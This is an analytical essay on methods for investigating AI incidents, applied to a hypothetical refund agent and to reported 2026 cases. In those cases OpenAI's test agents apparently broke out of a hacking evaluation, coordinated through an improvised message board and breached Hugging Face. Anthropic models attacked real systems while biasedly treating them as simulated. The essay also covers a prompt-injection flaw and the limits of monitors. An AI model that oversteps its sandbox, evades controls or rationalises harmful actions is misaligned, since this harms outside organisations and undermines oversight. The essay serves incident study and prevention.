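Investigators then easily move on to what people should have done. They search the organisation's files for a rule that somebody broke or information that somebody overlooked, and they can nearly always find one or the other. Dekker distinguishes data that was available, or physically there, from data that a person with particular tasks and limited attention could be expected to notice. The line about the whisk was available to the shop's employee, but if the employee was checking the log for rude replies, they could easily have read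 past a small refund.

Dekker wants investigators to ask why an action made sense to people at the time, instead of where they went wrong. He relies on the principle of local rationality, that people do what seems reasonable given their knowledge, their goals and the time they have. This is nearly true by definition, since Dekker argues that people would not have acted as they did unless it made sense to them. An engineer who skips a safety check to catch a train is also doing what makes sense to them, so the principle cannot show whether anyone acted well. It is useful mainly because it keeps investigators from ending their search at "carelessness".

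Reconstruction starts with a timeline. Dekker recommends writing it in the ordinary language of the job, so "read forty log entries in ten minutes" is better than "lost awareness of the risk". For an AI incident, giving the developer, the deployer and the user separate columns helps, because they seldom know the same things. Large organisations may need a column for each team. Every entry should record when an event happened and when each party learned of it. In the refund case, the customer knew about the false claim before sending it, the shop learned of it days later, and the developer might never have heard of it.

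The start of a timeline is as arbitrary as the end of a causal chain, for the same reason. Dekker suggests that investigators start with a decision or action close to the accident that seems to have set events in motion, explain why they started there, and then look into the background of that decision or action.

For each important moment, the investigator then tries to find out what people wanted, what they were paying attention to and what they believed was happening. Their goals may have conflicted, as when a team had to keep tests both safe and on schedule. *Local rationality questions* (Roe, 2024) lists questions that maternity care investigators can ask staff. One is how they would have described the situation to a colleague at that point, which encourages them to leave out what they learned afterwards.

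Interviews and records can still mislead. Dekker recalls a conversation about how far anyone can reconstruct the reasoning of people who can no longer explain it, in the *Epilogue* to the third edition of his guide to investigating human error. Investigators of AI incidents can usually still talk to the people involved. They may also have chat messages and incident tickets that staff wrote before anyone knew the outcome, which are better evidence than memories formed afterwards.

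The last step is to look for similar decisions that ended well. According to Dekker, people in many accidents were doing what they usually did, and it usually worked. Suppose the shop's staff had noticed 200 odd refunds that year and ignored them all, and only one led to a serious loss. Then ignoring odd refunds was normal practice, and disciplining one employee would not change it. If colleagues had always reported such refunds, the investigator should find out what was different this time. The comparison works only if the investigator selects cases by what people knew and not by what happened next.

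### OpenAI's responders, 27 June to 7 July

On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network, according to the company's technical report. On-call staff traced it to an evaluation using ExploitGym, the benchmark that tests whether models can exploit security flaws, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. This was the first of two security alerts connected with the same kind of test.

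On 4 July a shared software service that the agents used went down. Responders investigated the next day and found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the flaw they had found and brought a rebuilt version online. They also reported the flaw to the service's supplier. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

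The table separates what people at OpenAI apparently knew at each point from what the company had pieced together by August.

| Date | What people at OpenAI apparently knew | What OpenAI established later |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access. | Agents had been leaving messages for one another since 12 May. |
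| 27 June | On-call staff had traced the network scanning to an ExploitGym run. | Agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before. |
| 5–6 July | Responders had found the compromise and closed the flaw. Their leaders did not know about the message board. | Agents had been using the board to share what they learned. |
| 7 July | The service was running again with tighter restrictions. | Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face from 11 July. |

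If we read only the middle column, the decisions look fairly ordinary. People might expect a test of hacking ability to set off a security alert, so the on-call staff may have thought they had found a harmless explanation. In July the responders closed the hole, replaced the credentials and restored the service, as security teams commonly do after an intrusion. Early signs may even have been encouraging, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. OpenAI doesn't say whether the responders saw those attempts.

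These are guesses about why the decisions made sense, and the published inquiries offer little to check them against. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report included essentially none of its employees' reasoning. METR did not supply that reasoning either, because OpenAI's own investigation was outside the scope of its inquiry and nearly all the transcripts it reviewed came from 7 July or later.

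An investigator with full access could ask the on-call staff what they thought the scanning was, whether they had the authority to stop a run, and what would have been lost by stopping it. It would also help to know how often staff had traced an alert to an evaluation, let the evaluation continue, and been right to do so. OpenAI has published no such figure. If there were dozens of these cases, the advice on 27 June followed a normal practice, and the investigation should turn from the individuals to the practice.

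The table also shows that people within OpenAI knew different things, so it is too simple to say that "OpenAI knew". A team had noticed message-board activity in May, yet in July the leaders of the response were unaware that the board existed. It is harder to establish what the on-call staff knew in June. OpenAI writes that they linked the scanning to an evaluation "using Artifactory as an improvised message board" (Artifactory is the shared service). The staff may have recognised the message board that day without the information reaching the leaders, or they may have identified only the evaluation, with OpenAI adding the description later.

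Sabin (2026) adopted the first reading in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reporting that responders had traced the activity to agents using the board. If staff knew this, OpenAI needs to improve how teams pass on what they find. If they didn't, it needs to help on-call staff recognise this kind of behaviour. Notes written on 27 June could settle whether they knew, unlike a summary written in August.

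News coverage of the report shows how easily a statement that someone could have acted sooner becomes a claim that they should have. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". Constantin's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), went further, although the article quoted the original sentence. Sabin wrote that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) described multiple missed chances going back to late May.

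An earlier response might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI responded on 5 and 6 July, but agents were back on the internet within two days. Stopping the evaluations altogether would have prevented it, but that doesn't show that other responses would have. The headline also leaves out how the signals looked at the time.

In his later chapter *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff says his experiments owed much to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor. She showed that irrelevant information had obscured the signals before the attack. OpenAI's report lists the signals that mattered but omits the other alerts its staff handled in the same weeks. Without those alerts, nobody can tell how clearly the important signals stood out.

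Hindsight can also make a remedy look better than it is. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI also says it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitoring better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved. A monitor adjusted this way should do well on the same incident but may do much worse on the next one.

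### What a competent responder should have known

Some readers will suspect that this approach excuses negligence. If every decision made sense to the person who took it, nobody would ever seem to be at fault, and companies would have a defence for any failure.

Investigators should keep the explanation of a decision separate from the standard for judging it. Dekker's question helps explain why a responder acted as they did. To decide whether the responder was negligent, the investigator has to ask what a competent person in the same job should have known and done at the time. That includes anything such a person would have taken the trouble to find out, so ignorance is not always an excuse, but it excludes anything nobody could have learned until later.

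Hindsight can distort court judgments. After an earthquake killed about 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced a group of scientists and a former government official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein et al., 2016) suggests that the court, knowing about the earthquake, held that the group "should have known" more than it actually knew. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014 and shortened the official's sentence.

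On 27 June, a competent responder would probably have wanted to know whether the agents were staying within the limits of their test. If OpenAI's staff already knew that agents were using a shared service to communicate and move through the network, the agents were clearly outside those limits, and the staff's advice is hard to defend. If they knew only that a hacking test had set off a scanning alert, the advice is easier to accept, though perhaps they should still have looked further.

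OpenAI has since changed its rule, and staff should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false. If this rule had covered the June alert, staff would probably have had to stop the run. But it would be unfair to judge a June decision by a rule announced in August. An investigator could instead ask whether comparable organisations already had such a rule, or whether OpenAI's own instructions in June required something similar.

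The decision to resume on 7 July is more open to criticism, even without hindsight. The responders had found that someone had taken control of an internal service. They also revoked the agents' credentials and restricted what agents could request, which suggests they knew agents were responsible. If so, a competent responder should have asked whether agents facing the same tests would look for another way through, because repairing the flaw closed one route without changing how the agents behaved.

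This criticism does not require anyone to have predicted an attack on another company, which was probably much harder to foresee. One of the outside investigators published an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Even on 17 July, after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to check whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July.

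It is also unclear whose job it was to ask about the agents' behaviour. Security staff might reasonably have focused on the flaw and assumed that researchers would consider what the agents were likely to do next. OpenAI now plans to specify who decides when to pause a test and who approves restarting it, so these responsibilities may not have been clear in July. An investigator who traced the cause only as far as the person who approved the restart would miss this, and the next person in that position could make the same decision.

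The search may also lead to people with more authority. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report from 29 September. According to the newspaper, two employees had told top executives months earlier that they were worried about how OpenAI monitored its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

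Hindsight makes this warning stand out too, and a fair inquiry would establish how many other concerns the executives heard and how they dealt with them. But a competent executive could have checked whether the monitoring was adequate without foreseeing the attack. The pressure to finish on time may also have discouraged staff from stopping runs, though the extract Marcus reproduces contains no evidence that this pressure affected the on-call advice on 27 June.

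Investigators could check their own judgement with the method Caplan and colleagues used. They could take what responders knew on the evening before a restart, remove the names, and give the file to experienced responders at other companies. Some would receive a version that ends harmlessly, some one that ends in an attack, and some one with no ending.

If most people who weren't told how the incident ended would have restarted the tests, the decision met the profession's usual standard, and that standard may need to change. If most would have refused, criticism of the decision doesn't depend on hindsight. The Hugging Face incident is probably too famous to disguise, but the method could work for the many incidents that never reach the news.

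## Choosing a method for mapping several causes

Once investigators know who did what and when, most use an established method, such as a series of questions or a type of diagram, to work out how the causes fit together. Every method is based on an accident model, a general picture of how accidents arise. Investigators who picture a row of falling dominoes will look for the first domino, while those who picture a set of failed safeguards will look for each safeguard that should have worked. Many don't notice that they have chosen a model. Hollnagel and Macleod wrote in the bulletin of IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, that accident models are "rarely visible or explicitly recognised".

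*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight were based on the assumption that accidents happen when several lines of causes combine, and they generally directed investigators to people, technology, organisation and information. The paper argues that the causes investigators find reflect the model they started with. Those causes usually become the problems to fix, so whatever the model leaves out is likely to stay unfixed.

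A study of manuals can't show how much the model changes the findings of a real investigation. That would require several teams to investigate the same accident with different methods. Hollnagel and Speziali (2008), in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, point out that this very rarely happens, and that even when it does, there is no independent standard for deciding which team was right. The closest thing to such a test is a comparison of three methods, each with its own stopping point, on one train derailment.

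### The "five whys"

The simplest method, the "five whys", follows one chain of events. Toyota developed it for its factories. Investigators ask why a problem occurred, then why that cause occurred, and so on about five times. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) gives the example of a patient who arrived late in the operating theatre because staff had to replace a trolley with a broken safety rail. The rail was worn, nobody had checked it regularly, and the hospital may have had no maintenance schedule.

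Asking "why" five times is only a rule of thumb. The guidance tells teams to stop when they agree they have found a key reason. This is a weak rule for stopping, because people can agree on a cause that is merely familiar or convenient. The guidance also warns that the method gives only a "very superficial review" and should not be a main technique for investigating patient safety incidents in complex systems.

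In the refund case, two teams could each ask five sensible questions and finish in different organisations.

| | Chain through the shop | Chain through the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent refunded £600 after the thirty-day limit. | The agent refunded £600 after the thirty-day limit. |
| 2 | The refund tool had no cap. | The model treated a claim of approval as the approval. |
| 3 | Two engineers had built the agent in a hurry. | The developer had trained it mostly on truthful customers. |
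| 4 | The manager wanted it running by Christmas. | One round of testing had not exposed the weakness. |
| 5 | Christmas was the shop's busiest season. | No regulation required more testing. |

Both chains are accurate, but neither team would learn what the other found. The method also leads both teams to focus on the fifth answer, although the most useful remedy is probably a cap on refunds, which is the second answer in one chain and missing from the other.

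Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, makes the same objections with the example of a hospital patient who receives another patient's medicine. One chain of causes runs from an unchecked wristband to a missing wristband, a broken printer, a label jam and the printer's poor design. Another starts with two patients with similar names in one room and ends with a workplace culture of "just get the job done". A tree diagram of the incident contains 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes. Card calculates that a team that targets only one or two of these causes addresses less than 3% of the opportunities for improvement.

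That percentage counts every cause equally, so it doesn't measure how much safety the team gives up. One good remedy may improve safety more than fifty poor ones. Card points out that if staff could not give medicine without first scanning a wristband, the reason the printer had jammed would hardly matter for this kind of error. But a team that has followed only one chain doesn't know what the other remedies are, so it can't tell whether it has found a good one.

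A chain can also identify the right cause and still lead to a remedy that fails. Trainers often teach the five whys with a story about pigeon droppings on the Washington Monument. The real case was at the Lincoln Memorial, where swarms of midges flew into the lit walls at sunset, so the walls needed frequent cleaning. Turning the lights on an hour later reduced the midges by about 85%. But tourists who had driven hundreds of miles to take photographs complained every day, and the change was reversed. Card would reserve the five whys for the classroom, where this story teaches students to look more widely as well as further back.

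### Layers of defence

James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model represents an organisation's defences as slices of cheese. The holes are weaknesses, and an accident happens when holes in every slice line up. Some holes are active failures, the unsafe acts of people close to the accident. Others are latent conditions, which designers and managers created earlier, sometimes by years. Investigators work backwards from the accident and look for both.

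In the refund case, the slices might be the model's training, the shop's instructions to the agent, a cap on the refund tool, an employee who confirms large payments, and another who reads the log. Mapping slices is better than tracing a chain because the investigator has to list the defences that could have stopped the payment, including those the shop never had.

Critics including Dekker, Hollnagel and Leveson say that the Swiss Cheese Model still describes accidents as a sequence and oversimplifies how causes interact. *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) also reports the reply from Reason and colleagues that contributing factors come together from different levels of an organisation, and that Reason never meant the picture to be a detailed method.

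Leveson's more specific objection is that failures in different defences can have common causes. Reason wrote that a hazard has only a very small chance of passing through holes in all the defences at once, which is true if the holes are unrelated. When toxic gas escaped from the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, several protective systems were out of operation, including the vent scrubber, the flare tower and the refrigeration unit. If each had failed independently, this would have been a once-in-a-lifetime coincidence, but Leveson traces the failures to engineering and management decisions with common origins, at a plant that had been losing money and skilled workers.

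Gaps in safeguards can occur together far more often when they share a cause. Suppose that one shop in ten has no refund cap, one in ten has nobody to confirm large payments, and one in ten never reads its logs. If these gaps are independent, one shop in 1,000 has all three. If the same hurried tenth of shops has all the gaps, the figure is one in ten. An investigator who finds several gaps should therefore look for a common cause, such as the rush to finish before Christmas.

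The model leads investigators to look for causes in management, and they tend to stop there. The ATSB's version has five levels: events, individual actions, local conditions, risk controls and organisational influences. Anyone who wants to examine the regulator has to add a sixth. Some critics warn that investigators who apply the model too rigidly may attribute an accident entirely to senior managers and overlook what people on the front line did.

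### AcciMap

Jens Rasmussen's AcciMap is a diagram whose levels extend beyond the organisation. From bottom to top, the levels are equipment and surroundings; physical processes and people's actions; technical and operational management; company management; regulators and industry associations; and government. Investigators write each decision, action or consequence in a box at the appropriate level and draw arrows to whatever it influenced, so several branches can appear on one page.

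Rasmussen designed the method around the idea that many people, each doing normal work under pressure to produce more at lower cost, gradually create the conditions for an accident. An ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour then sets it off. Leveson quotes this account to support her view that another event would have triggered the accident anyway.

Investigators can stop tracing causes at the top of the diagram, or within it by marking a cause as a precondition that needs no further evaluation. The mark helps readers see where the investigators chose to stop, but not whether the choice was a good one. The method offers little practical guidance on how to make that choice.

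An AcciMap of the refund case would put the missing regulation near the top, the shop's Christmas deadline at the level of company management, and the uncapped tool at the bottom. The developer's testing budget would also go at the company management level, but it belongs to a different company, so the investigator would have to label each box with its organisation. Leveson objects that Rasmussen's model concentrates on how people operate a system and treats its design as coming from outside. In an AI incident, training would then be at the edge of the map, even though it shapes much of what the model does.

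### STAMP and CAST

Leveson's own accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller is any person, organisation or device meant to keep something else within safe limits. It acts on whatever is below it through rules, settings or commands, and relies on feedback to learn what is happening there. It also needs a reasonably accurate picture of what it controls, which Leveson calls a process model. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, sometimes even though no part has broken.

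Investigators apply STAMP through a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP). It has nine steps, which they don't have to complete in order:

1. Identify the system and the hazard. Here, these are the shop's refund process and the payment of money that a customer is not owed.
2. State the safety constraints, such as "no refund after thirty days unless a manager has approved it".
3. Draw the control structure, showing who was responsible for enforcing each constraint, what controls they had and what feedback they received.
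4. List the events that led directly to the loss.
5. Examine the lowest level, usually physical equipment. In the refund case it is the payment software.
6. Move up the structure and find out how and why each level allowed inadequate control at the level below.
7. Look for failures of communication and coordination across the whole structure.
8. Find out how the structure changed over time, and whether its safeguards had weakened.
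9. Make recommendations.

Leveson demonstrates CAST on Citichem, a fictional chemical plant where rainwater gets into a storage tank and the resulting gas cloud kills more than 400 people. The plant manager restarts a production unit while safety equipment is not working. The investigator asks what the manager knew and finds that the manager wrongly believed the pumps had been overhauled and had not heard about the water in the tank. The company was also demanding more production and might have closed the plant if it fell short. The analysis then extends to the company's head office and the town. The hospital could not prepare for the victims because Citichem kept its chemicals secret, and the city council had refused to pay for a new evacuation plan.

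The table shows a control structure for the refund case, with a few more invented details.

| Controller | What it should have done | Why the safeguard failed | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Refuse late refunds without approval | The model treated the customer's claim as the approval | Its tools showed orders but not managers' approvals |
| The shop's engineers and manager | Limit what the agent could pay | They left the refund tool uncapped in the rush before Christmas | The developer's advice on caps was in a chapter for banks |
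| The employee reading the log | Report odd refunds | The employee was checking for rude replies | Nobody had explained that refunds could go wrong |
| The developer | Train and test the model to handle false claims | It spent its one round of testing on other dangers | Shops seldom reported wrong refunds |
| Legislators | Require adequate testing | They had written no rule | They too received few reports |

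The last column shows a connection missing from both chains, which is that the developer and the legislators lacked the same information. A simple way for shops to report wrong refunds might help them both. The agent's row also suggests letting the agent look up whether a manager has approved a refund, which needs no change to the model.

None of the rows is the root cause. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* teaches students to avoid "root cause seduction", the comforting belief that an accident has one root cause and that removing it will bring the system under control. Organisations with this belief fix one symptom after another and keep having the same accident.

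Investigators using CAST still choose where to stop, and they do so when they draw the control structure. The table ends with legislators only because nobody added the voters who elected them. Leveson's Citichem analysis does include the public, giving local residents a responsibility to find out about nearby hazards while acknowledging that they often had no way to get the information.

The residents also show how much judgement the method requires. Leveson wants CAST to explain accidents without assigning blame, but investigators have to decide what each controller was responsible for after learning what went wrong. Anyone who knows about the £600 can easily write a constraint that would have prevented it. Leveson suggests comparing the control structure with the industry's standards and best practices, which would make the analysis less arbitrary, but this works less well in an industry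 that is still writing its standards than in an older one.

### Three analyses of one derailment

On 23 February 2007 an express train derailed near Grayrigg in north-west England, killing one passenger and seriously injuring 30 people. It had run over a faulty set of points, the movable rails that direct trains from one track to another. The bars that held these rails in position had failed one after another. A local track manager had agreed to inspect the points on 18 February, along with other work, but forgot, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as done. The official investigation also found that Network Rail, which manages Britain's railway tracks, did not fully understand what maintenance the points required.

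Underwood and Waterson reanalysed the accident with three methods, using the official report. Underwood applied the ATSB's version of the Swiss cheese model and then STAMP, following the steps of CAST except for making recommendations. Waterson drew the AcciMap. They checked each other's work and discussed disagreements until they agreed.

In the ATSB analysis, a few individual actions mattered, including the forgotten inspection, but unfavourable conditions and weak safeguards were much more numerous. Network Rail's approach to maintenance had undermined many of those safeguards. The researchers added a level for the regulator, but did not find that the regulator had significantly affected how Network Rail managed maintenance.

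The AcciMap included much of the same material but showed more clearly the circumstances in which managers made decisions. It showed, for example, that local track access policies had left less time for inspections. Unlike either diagram, the STAMP analysis showed how missing feedback had affected managers, because it required the researchers to work out what each part of the railway was responsible for and what information it received.

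Each analysis also had gaps. The AcciMap's top level, national government, was empty because the official report contained nothing to put there. With STAMP, the researchers could not establish whether changes at Network Rail since 2002 had gradually made an accident more likely. The ATSB analysis was more complete by the standards of its own method, but it did not explain why the organisation's problems existed.

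STAMP took about twice as long as either of the other methods, and its results filled several documents, while the others each produced a single diagram. Underwood and Waterson concluded that the ATSB's model suits working investigators, who are short of time and have to explain their findings to others, and that STAMP may suit researchers better. They judged AcciMap the least reliable of the three because it comes with the least guidance, but they did not test whether different people would produce the same map.

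All three methods led from the broken bars to the same company's management, which counts a little against the claim that investigators find what they look for. The results also give only modest support to Leveson's claim that CAST produces a very different view of an accident, even when the analysis is based on an existing report. But the comparison probably underestimates the influence of accident models. A model affects which witnesses investigators interview and which documents they request, and the official investigators had already made those choices before Underwood and Waterson began. Those choices may be why the government level is empty, although the investigators may also have lacked the time or evidence to fill it.

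The comparison can't settle the matter, because it involved only two researchers and one accident. It also doesn't show which method would prevent more accidents, since the researchers made no recommendations. It does suggest that investigators should choose a method before they collect evidence, because a better diagram can't make up for missing facts.

### A framework for AI agents

Hollnagel and Speziali estimate that accident investigation methods typically lag behind changes in technology and organisations by twenty years or more. Ezell and colleagues try to close this gap for AI agents with a framework that sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and lists the records investigators need to examine each. System factors include the model's training, the system prompt, which contains standing instructions for the model, and the scaffolding, the ordinary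 software that connects the model to its tools.

Cognitive errors can occur at four points. In the refund case, the agent might have overlooked the purchase date, an error of observation. It might have mistaken the customer's claim for a real approval, an error of understanding. It might have noticed that nobody had confirmed the approval but paid anyway because its training favoured satisfied customers, an error of decision-making. Or it might have decided on a £60 goodwill payment but entered £600, an error of action. The shop loses the same amount in each case, but a clearer display of the purchase date would help prevent only the first error.

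To tell these errors apart, the investigator needs the model's written reasoning, replies and actions. These can also provide evidence of system and contextual factors, although the written reasoning does not always accurately describe how the model reached its answer. For contextual factors, the most useful records are the customer's messages, the information the tools returned, and details of the tools, including their permissions, errors and state before and after use. For system factors, the investigator needs the system prompt, scaffolding logs, training documentation and a log of recent changes. Rerunning the incident also requires the same version of the model with the same settings.

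Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that a malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could name a likely factor in each of the framework's three categories. The scaffolding had not filtered out the malicious instructions, Copilot had access to the inbox containing them, and the model had followed them. But without the model's reasoning and the logs, they could not tell what kind of error had occurred. The model might have mistaken the instructions for the user's, or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway.

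The framework covers little of what happens inside the organisations behind the agent. Aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System has four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision, and the organisation. The framework has rough equivalents of only the first two. A change log might show that the developer altered the training data in March, but the framework has no category for a manager who dismissed a tester's objections to the change.

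The deployer's role is even harder to see. The shop's uncapped refund tool would count as excessive tool access, a contextual factor, which makes it look like part of the agent's surroundings rather than a decision or oversight by people at the shop. No category covers the employee who read the log. System factors can also combine the work of two organisations, because the developer trained the model while the shop may have written the system prompt and scaffolding.

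Ezell and colleagues say that their list is incomplete and that investigators should be able to add to it. One way to do so is to put their framework inside a control structure. The investigator would use the three categories to analyse the agent's row, then ask who set each system or contextual factor, what they knew about it and who was supposed to check it. For the uncapped tool, these questions would lead the investigator to the engineers, their manager and the developer's manual.

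### Matching the method to the incident

No method is best for every incident. To help investigators choose, the study by Hollnagel and Speziali gives six questions:

- Has something similar happened before?
- Did the organisation have procedures for responding?
- Did people bring the situation under control quickly?
- Did the accident stay within one part of the system?
- Were the consequences familiar?
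- Were they in proportion to the event that started it?

If most of the answers are yes, a simple method may be enough. The Swedish nuclear regulator, which commissioned the study, noted that most of the incidents its industry investigates do not need the most powerful methods.

A single wrong refund would get mostly yes answers, and the shop could probably work out what to fix first by spending an afternoon listing the defences that failed. The Hugging Face incident would get mostly no answers, because it involved several systems and two companies, continued for days, and began with a test that nobody expected to harm an outsider. Mapping the control structure would be worth the extra work there, particularly for examining what different teams at OpenAI knew and whom they told.

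That extra work is an obstacle. Wong (2021), in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, considers CAST more effective than the usual ways of analysing healthcare incidents, but found that lack of time and knowledge limited its use. A developer that receives thousands of reports about wrong refunds can't draw a control structure for each. It could review most of them briefly and reserve CAST for serious cases and for groups of similar reports.

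AI agents also fit awkwardly into the scheme behind the six questions. Hollnagel and Speziali classify systems by how quickly trouble in one part spreads to others, and by how easily people can describe the system before it changes. They consider root cause analysis suitable when trouble spreads slowly and the system is easy to describe. In their view, the Swiss cheese model also works when trouble spreads quickly, and STAMP is for systems that are hard to describe and in which trouble spreads quickly. They found no method for systems that are hard to describe but in which trouble spreads slowly, such as universities, research companies and other social organisations, because few notable accidents had happened in them.

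The refund agent may belong in that empty category. Its mistake cost £600 and spread no further, but nobody can fully explain how the customer's message led to the payment, and the developer may replace the model before the investigation ends. A simple map of the shop is enough to show why the tool had no cap, but the investigator has to experiment on the model itself to find out why it treated the customer's claim as true.

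## Tracing causes into the model and its training

If the shop's investigator stops at "the model misread the message," the finding is true but doesn't explain why the mistake happened. This model may make it often, nearly any model might make it with the same message and tools, or the shop may have had one unlucky run in a thousand. The shop might switch models if the mistake is peculiar to this one, but switching would waste money if every model makes it.

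To find out whether a failure is particular to one model, the investigator has to rerun the conversation many times and then try it with other models. Suppose a shop's model wrongly pays a refund in 40 runs out of 100, while other models do so in two or three. The shop can reasonably stop there, because it can change models but can't retrain one. The developer can retrain the model, so it would start its own investigation from that result.

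Investigators can try to establish why a model acted as it did by reading its transcript and then experimenting on the model, which some researchers call "model forensics". Anthropic and AISI both did this after the incidents of 2026, and Anthropic changed its diagnosis as a result.

### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

Anthropic began reviewing its test runs on 23 July, found three incidents the next day, and published its account on 30 July. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company it mistook for part of the exercise. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems and stopped after recognising the target was real.

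Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. In Anthropic's account, the models were falsely told that they had no internet access. They trusted this and so believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they reached were simulated. The search for causes largely ended at the misconfigured test.

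A misconfiguration was a natural place to stop because it is a familiar kind of cause and Anthropic could fix it quickly. But some of the evidence in the July account already fitted that diagnosis badly. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then argued that the internet it was using was staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic described this reasoning and criticised how far the model went, but did not treat either as the main problem.

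A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as an operational failure and also as evidence of two alignment problems. Anthropic set these out at length on 9 September. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude had said.

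By then Anthropic had widened its search from 141,006 runs to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which a Claude model then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

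The four incidents involved only seven runs, but seven in 481 million is not a useful estimate of how often the models behave this way. Most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models had no opportunity to attack outside systems. The larger search makes it less likely that Anthropic missed a serious incident, but it doesn't explain why the incidents it found happened.

In September, Anthropic still called the configuration error it had diagnosed in July the proximate cause, meaning the one closest to the incidents. But it no longer treated that error as a sufficient explanation of what the models did once they were online.

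### What the models wrote and how they answered questions

Models such as Mythos 5 write out reasoning between actions. To check that reasoning, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each computer output from the incident, without the preceding context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the original transcript, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of cases. It had treated 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

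This shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but the gap between 1% and 79% probably exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked during the incident. The copies also had not seen Anthropic's instructions, which told the model that it had no internet access. Anyone who trusted that statement had some reason to take realistic output for a good imitation, so part of the gap may come from Anthropic's false statement. Asking the copies the same question with those instructions included would help show how much.

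A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record of what influences it, and developers can accidentally make this worse. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had trained on models' written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide how it really reasons.

Investigators can also question the model. Anthropic cut the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model at each one whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250, out of nearly 1,900, and was near zero when the model published the package, although the evidence that the internet was real had been growing.

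The answers depended on how Anthropic asked. When it described a question as a private note that the people running the test would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. In 75% of cases, Opus 4.7 answered that it had authorisation to enter the real company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

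An investigator who asked Opus 4.7 only the first question might conclude that the model had acted on an honest mistake, and one who also asked the second might conclude that it had known better. Neither conclusion is reliable. The second question may have led the model to consider something that played no part in its actions. Investigators have the same difficulty with human witnesses, but with a model they can vary the wording of a question across a hundred identical copies.

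Interpretability tools examine the numbers a model computes while it produces text, so they offer evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. One of Anthropic's tools turns these numbers into short descriptions in ordinary language. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them (19%) the tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real.

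Anthropic calls this weak evidence because the tool's descriptions are sometimes made up. To interpret the 19%, we would need to know how often the tool produces the same description when a model really is in a simulation. A second tool, which Anthropic did compare with a control, found slightly more signs of words such as "perhaps" when the model was describing its environment as simulated (11.6%, against 8.2% in the control). These results are consistent with Mythos 5 having doubts it did not write down, but they cannot establish that on their own.

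### Changing the evidence and running it again

In a replay experiment, the investigator changes something in the transcript and observes whether the model acts differently. This applies the counterfactual test without requiring the model to explain itself. The table gives some of Anthropic's results.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | Acted outside the test environment in about 45% |
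| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | Still about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that a system was live on the public internet | Never published the package by its original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Acted against the real company in about 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a business that had existed for years | About 67% |
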